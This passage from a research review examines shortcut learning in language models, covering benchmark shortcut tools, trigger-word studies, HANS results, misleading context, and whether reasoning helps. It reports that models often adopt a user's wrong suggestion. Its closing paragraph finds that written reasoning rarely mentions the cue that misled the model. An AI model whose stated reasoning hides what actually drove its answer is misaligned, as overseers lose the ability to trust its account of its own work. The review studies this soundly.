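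*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for checking benchmarks that distinguishes using a shortcut from inferring the missing question. The tool flags a question as having a shortcut only if models choose the right option without seeing the question and also fail to guess what the question was. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, models could answer 83% of the questions from the options alone, but the tool flagged only 6%.

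Ten models that saw the whole question averaged 73% on the flagged questions across 12 benchmarks, compared with 77% on the rest. Removing the flagged questions left the models' ranking unchanged. If the models had relied on these shortcuts in normal use, they should have done better on the flagged questions, unless those questions are harder in other ways. A model's ability to guess from the options is therefore weak evidence of how it answers when it can read the question.

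### Larger models and misleading cues

Two older studies concluded that larger prompted models are more prone to shortcuts. In the first, *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) put four labelled examples of a task, such as judging film reviews, in the prompt. They added a trigger (a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut.") to every example with one of the labels, then added the same trigger to test texts with the other label. A model that follows the trigger gets these texts wrong.

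The table shows their results for OPT, a family of models from before 2023, averaged over four datasets.

| OPT model | Accuracy without triggers | Points lost, trigger word | Points lost, trigger sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 84% | 8.8 | 29.6 |
| 2.7 billion | 83% | 5.4 | 30.9 |
| 6.7 billion | 87% | 9.4 | 29.5 |
| 13 billion | 90% | 18.9 | 32.9 |

Only the largest model stands out when the trigger is a word. Size made almost no difference with the trigger sentence, and the largest model was still slightly more accurate than the smallest after its loss. Tang and colleagues also report that the smaller of two GPT-2 models lost much less accuracy than the larger one, but the smaller model started at about 50%, which is chance level, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

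They say the trend also holds for extracting information from text, but their figures don't support this. When the task was to find a film director's name, a trigger word lowered performance by 15.6 points in the smallest OPT model and by 6.6 in the largest.

This test also differs from the NLI ones because the model learns the cue from the prompt. The trigger and the meaning of the text both fit all four examples, so a model that follows the trigger has found a real pattern, though not the one the researchers intended. A larger model may simply be better at finding patterns in its prompt.

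The second study, *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), used HANS to test three sizes of LLaMA 2, among other models. The figures below are accuracies on non-entailed pairs, where the HANS heuristics fail, averaged over the three heuristics.

| Prompt | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 2 13B | LLaMA 2 70B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 37% | 16% | 43% | 85% |
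| With three MNLI examples | 56% | 24% | 3% | 88% |
| Instruction to reason step by step | 41% | 58% | 47% | 85% |
| Both | 38% | 40% | 53% | 85% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger LLaMA 2 models rely more on shortcuts unless they reason first. This trend was clear when the prompt included examples, and the largest model then answered "entailment" to nearly everything. When the prompt had only an instruction, however, the largest model did best and the mid-sized one did worst.

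Even the trend with examples is mostly a difference in how often the models answer "entailment". When they answered directly, all three sizes scored between 51% and 58% averaged over entailed and non-entailed pairs, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Their preferred answer determined which pairs they got wrong. GPT-4 averaged about 90%.

Negation was harder for GPT-4. When Yuan and colleagues added a tautology such as "and green is not red" to the end of each MNLI hypothesis, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. It also answered "contradiction" more often, as expected if it relied on the keyword shortcut. But some of the loss may come from the odd wording, since repeating a phrase like "red is red" five times lowered accuracy to 67.4%.

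No one appears to have published HANS scores for models released in 2025 or 2026. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024), the newest comparison of model sizes, tested Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, before instruction tuning. All three models did poorly without examples in the prompt. With examples, the larger models did better on HANS, MNLI and ANLI. The paper found almost no text from HANS in the pretraining data it checked, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the results.

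The difference from LLaMA 2 may be partly due to the examples. Yuan and colleagues took theirs from MNLI, where counterexamples to the overlap rule are very rare, while Madaan and colleagues seem to have taken theirs from the benchmark they were testing. A model could learn from a few HANS examples that overlap is unreliable. Madaan and colleagues' overall scores also don't show whether the larger models were less misled by overlap or just better at inference in general.

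The effect of size may also depend on the kind of misleading text. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, put a short text before a factual prompt such as "The capital of Germany is" and measured how much this raised the score of a wrong word from that text. The score here is the logit, the number a model gives each possible next token before softmax turns the numbers into probabilities. In the Cerebras-GPT family, the average effects were:

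| Text before the prompt | 111 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| A false claim ("The capital of Germany is Munich.") | +9.69 | +2.30 |
| A random word ("Calculator.") | +0.82 | +1.97 |

As models got larger, false claims affected them less and random words affected them more. Both effects followed power laws in the number of parameters, with exponents of −0.33 for false claims and +0.22 for random words. The Pythia family showed the same pattern. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better both at copying from the prompt and at rejecting claims that conflict with what they learned in training, and that a random word contains no claim to reject.

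These results are changes in logits, which may leave the model's answer unchanged. Raising the logit of "Calculator" by 2 multiplies its odds against an unaffected word by about seven, but "Berlin" will almost always remain more likely. *Too Big to Fool* (2024) measured answers and reports that within each model family, larger models lost less accuracy to misleading hints, which agrees with the result for false claims. The result for random words fits Tang and colleagues' claim that larger models respond more to meaningless triggers, but it is weak evidence that such words cause more mistakes.

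### Reasoning before answering

Grok 4.7 was the only model in Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's experiments that reasoned before answering, and it retained almost as much on ANLI without nouns (38%) as on MNLI (43%). They call it the only exception to the general pattern, but the contrast is less sharp than they suggest. They say every other system retained at least twice as much on MNLI as on ANLI, yet they report 36% and 23% for Mistral Large 3. They also tested Grok on only 400 pairs per task and could not correct for answer bias.

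On the new pairs, Grok behaved like the other models. When nouns were removed, it retained 50% on the MNLI-style pairs and 42% on the cue-free ones. Among the MNLI-style pairs, it lost 22.7 points less on those that a hypothesis-only classifier could solve. Reasoning therefore didn't stop it from using cues when the damaged text contained little other useful information.

Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning stops cues from misleading a model. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, an instruction to reason step by step raised LLaMA 2 13B's accuracy from 1% to 42% on non-entailed pairs where the constituent heuristic fails. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 80% to 94% on those pairs, but fell from 74% to 61% where the subsequence heuristic fails.

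Reasoning does little to protect newer models from irrelevant information. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on questions from a graduate economics exam, with and without an irrelevant passage. Models that reason by default were more accurate overall, but the passage reduced their accuracy as much as it did for the other models.

*Towards Evaluting Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (2025) tested whether phrases such as "wait, let me think" make models favour a wrong answer. Reasoning models resisted these phrases about 10% less well than standard models of similar size. However, the wrong answer was always the second option, so a preference for that position could have contributed to this result.

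Reasoning seems to help most when a model can work out the answer without the cue. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) reports an experiment with Tulu, an openly available language model, on questions it could answer correctly. Each prompt included a wrong suggestion, "I think the answer is X". On arithmetic questions, the final version of Tulu gave the suggested answer 90% of the time when it answered directly, but 1% after reasoning. On knowledge questions, reasoning lowered the rate only from 96% to 65%.

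This matches both the wider evidence on step-by-step reasoning and the theory of sensitivity. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), reports that step-by-step reasoning brings large gains mainly in mathematics and symbolic logic. Hahn and Rofin showed that writing out intermediate results turns one highly sensitive computation into many steps of low sensitivity. When a problem can be divided this way, as recalling a fact cannot, a preference for low-sensitivity functions no longer favours the cue over the correct method.

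A model's written reasoning may not reveal that a cue misled it. In 109 cases, Tulu or a related model reasoned about a knowledge question and then accepted a wrong suggestion. A keyword search of the reasoning found two possible mentions of the suggestion, but neither actually referred to it.
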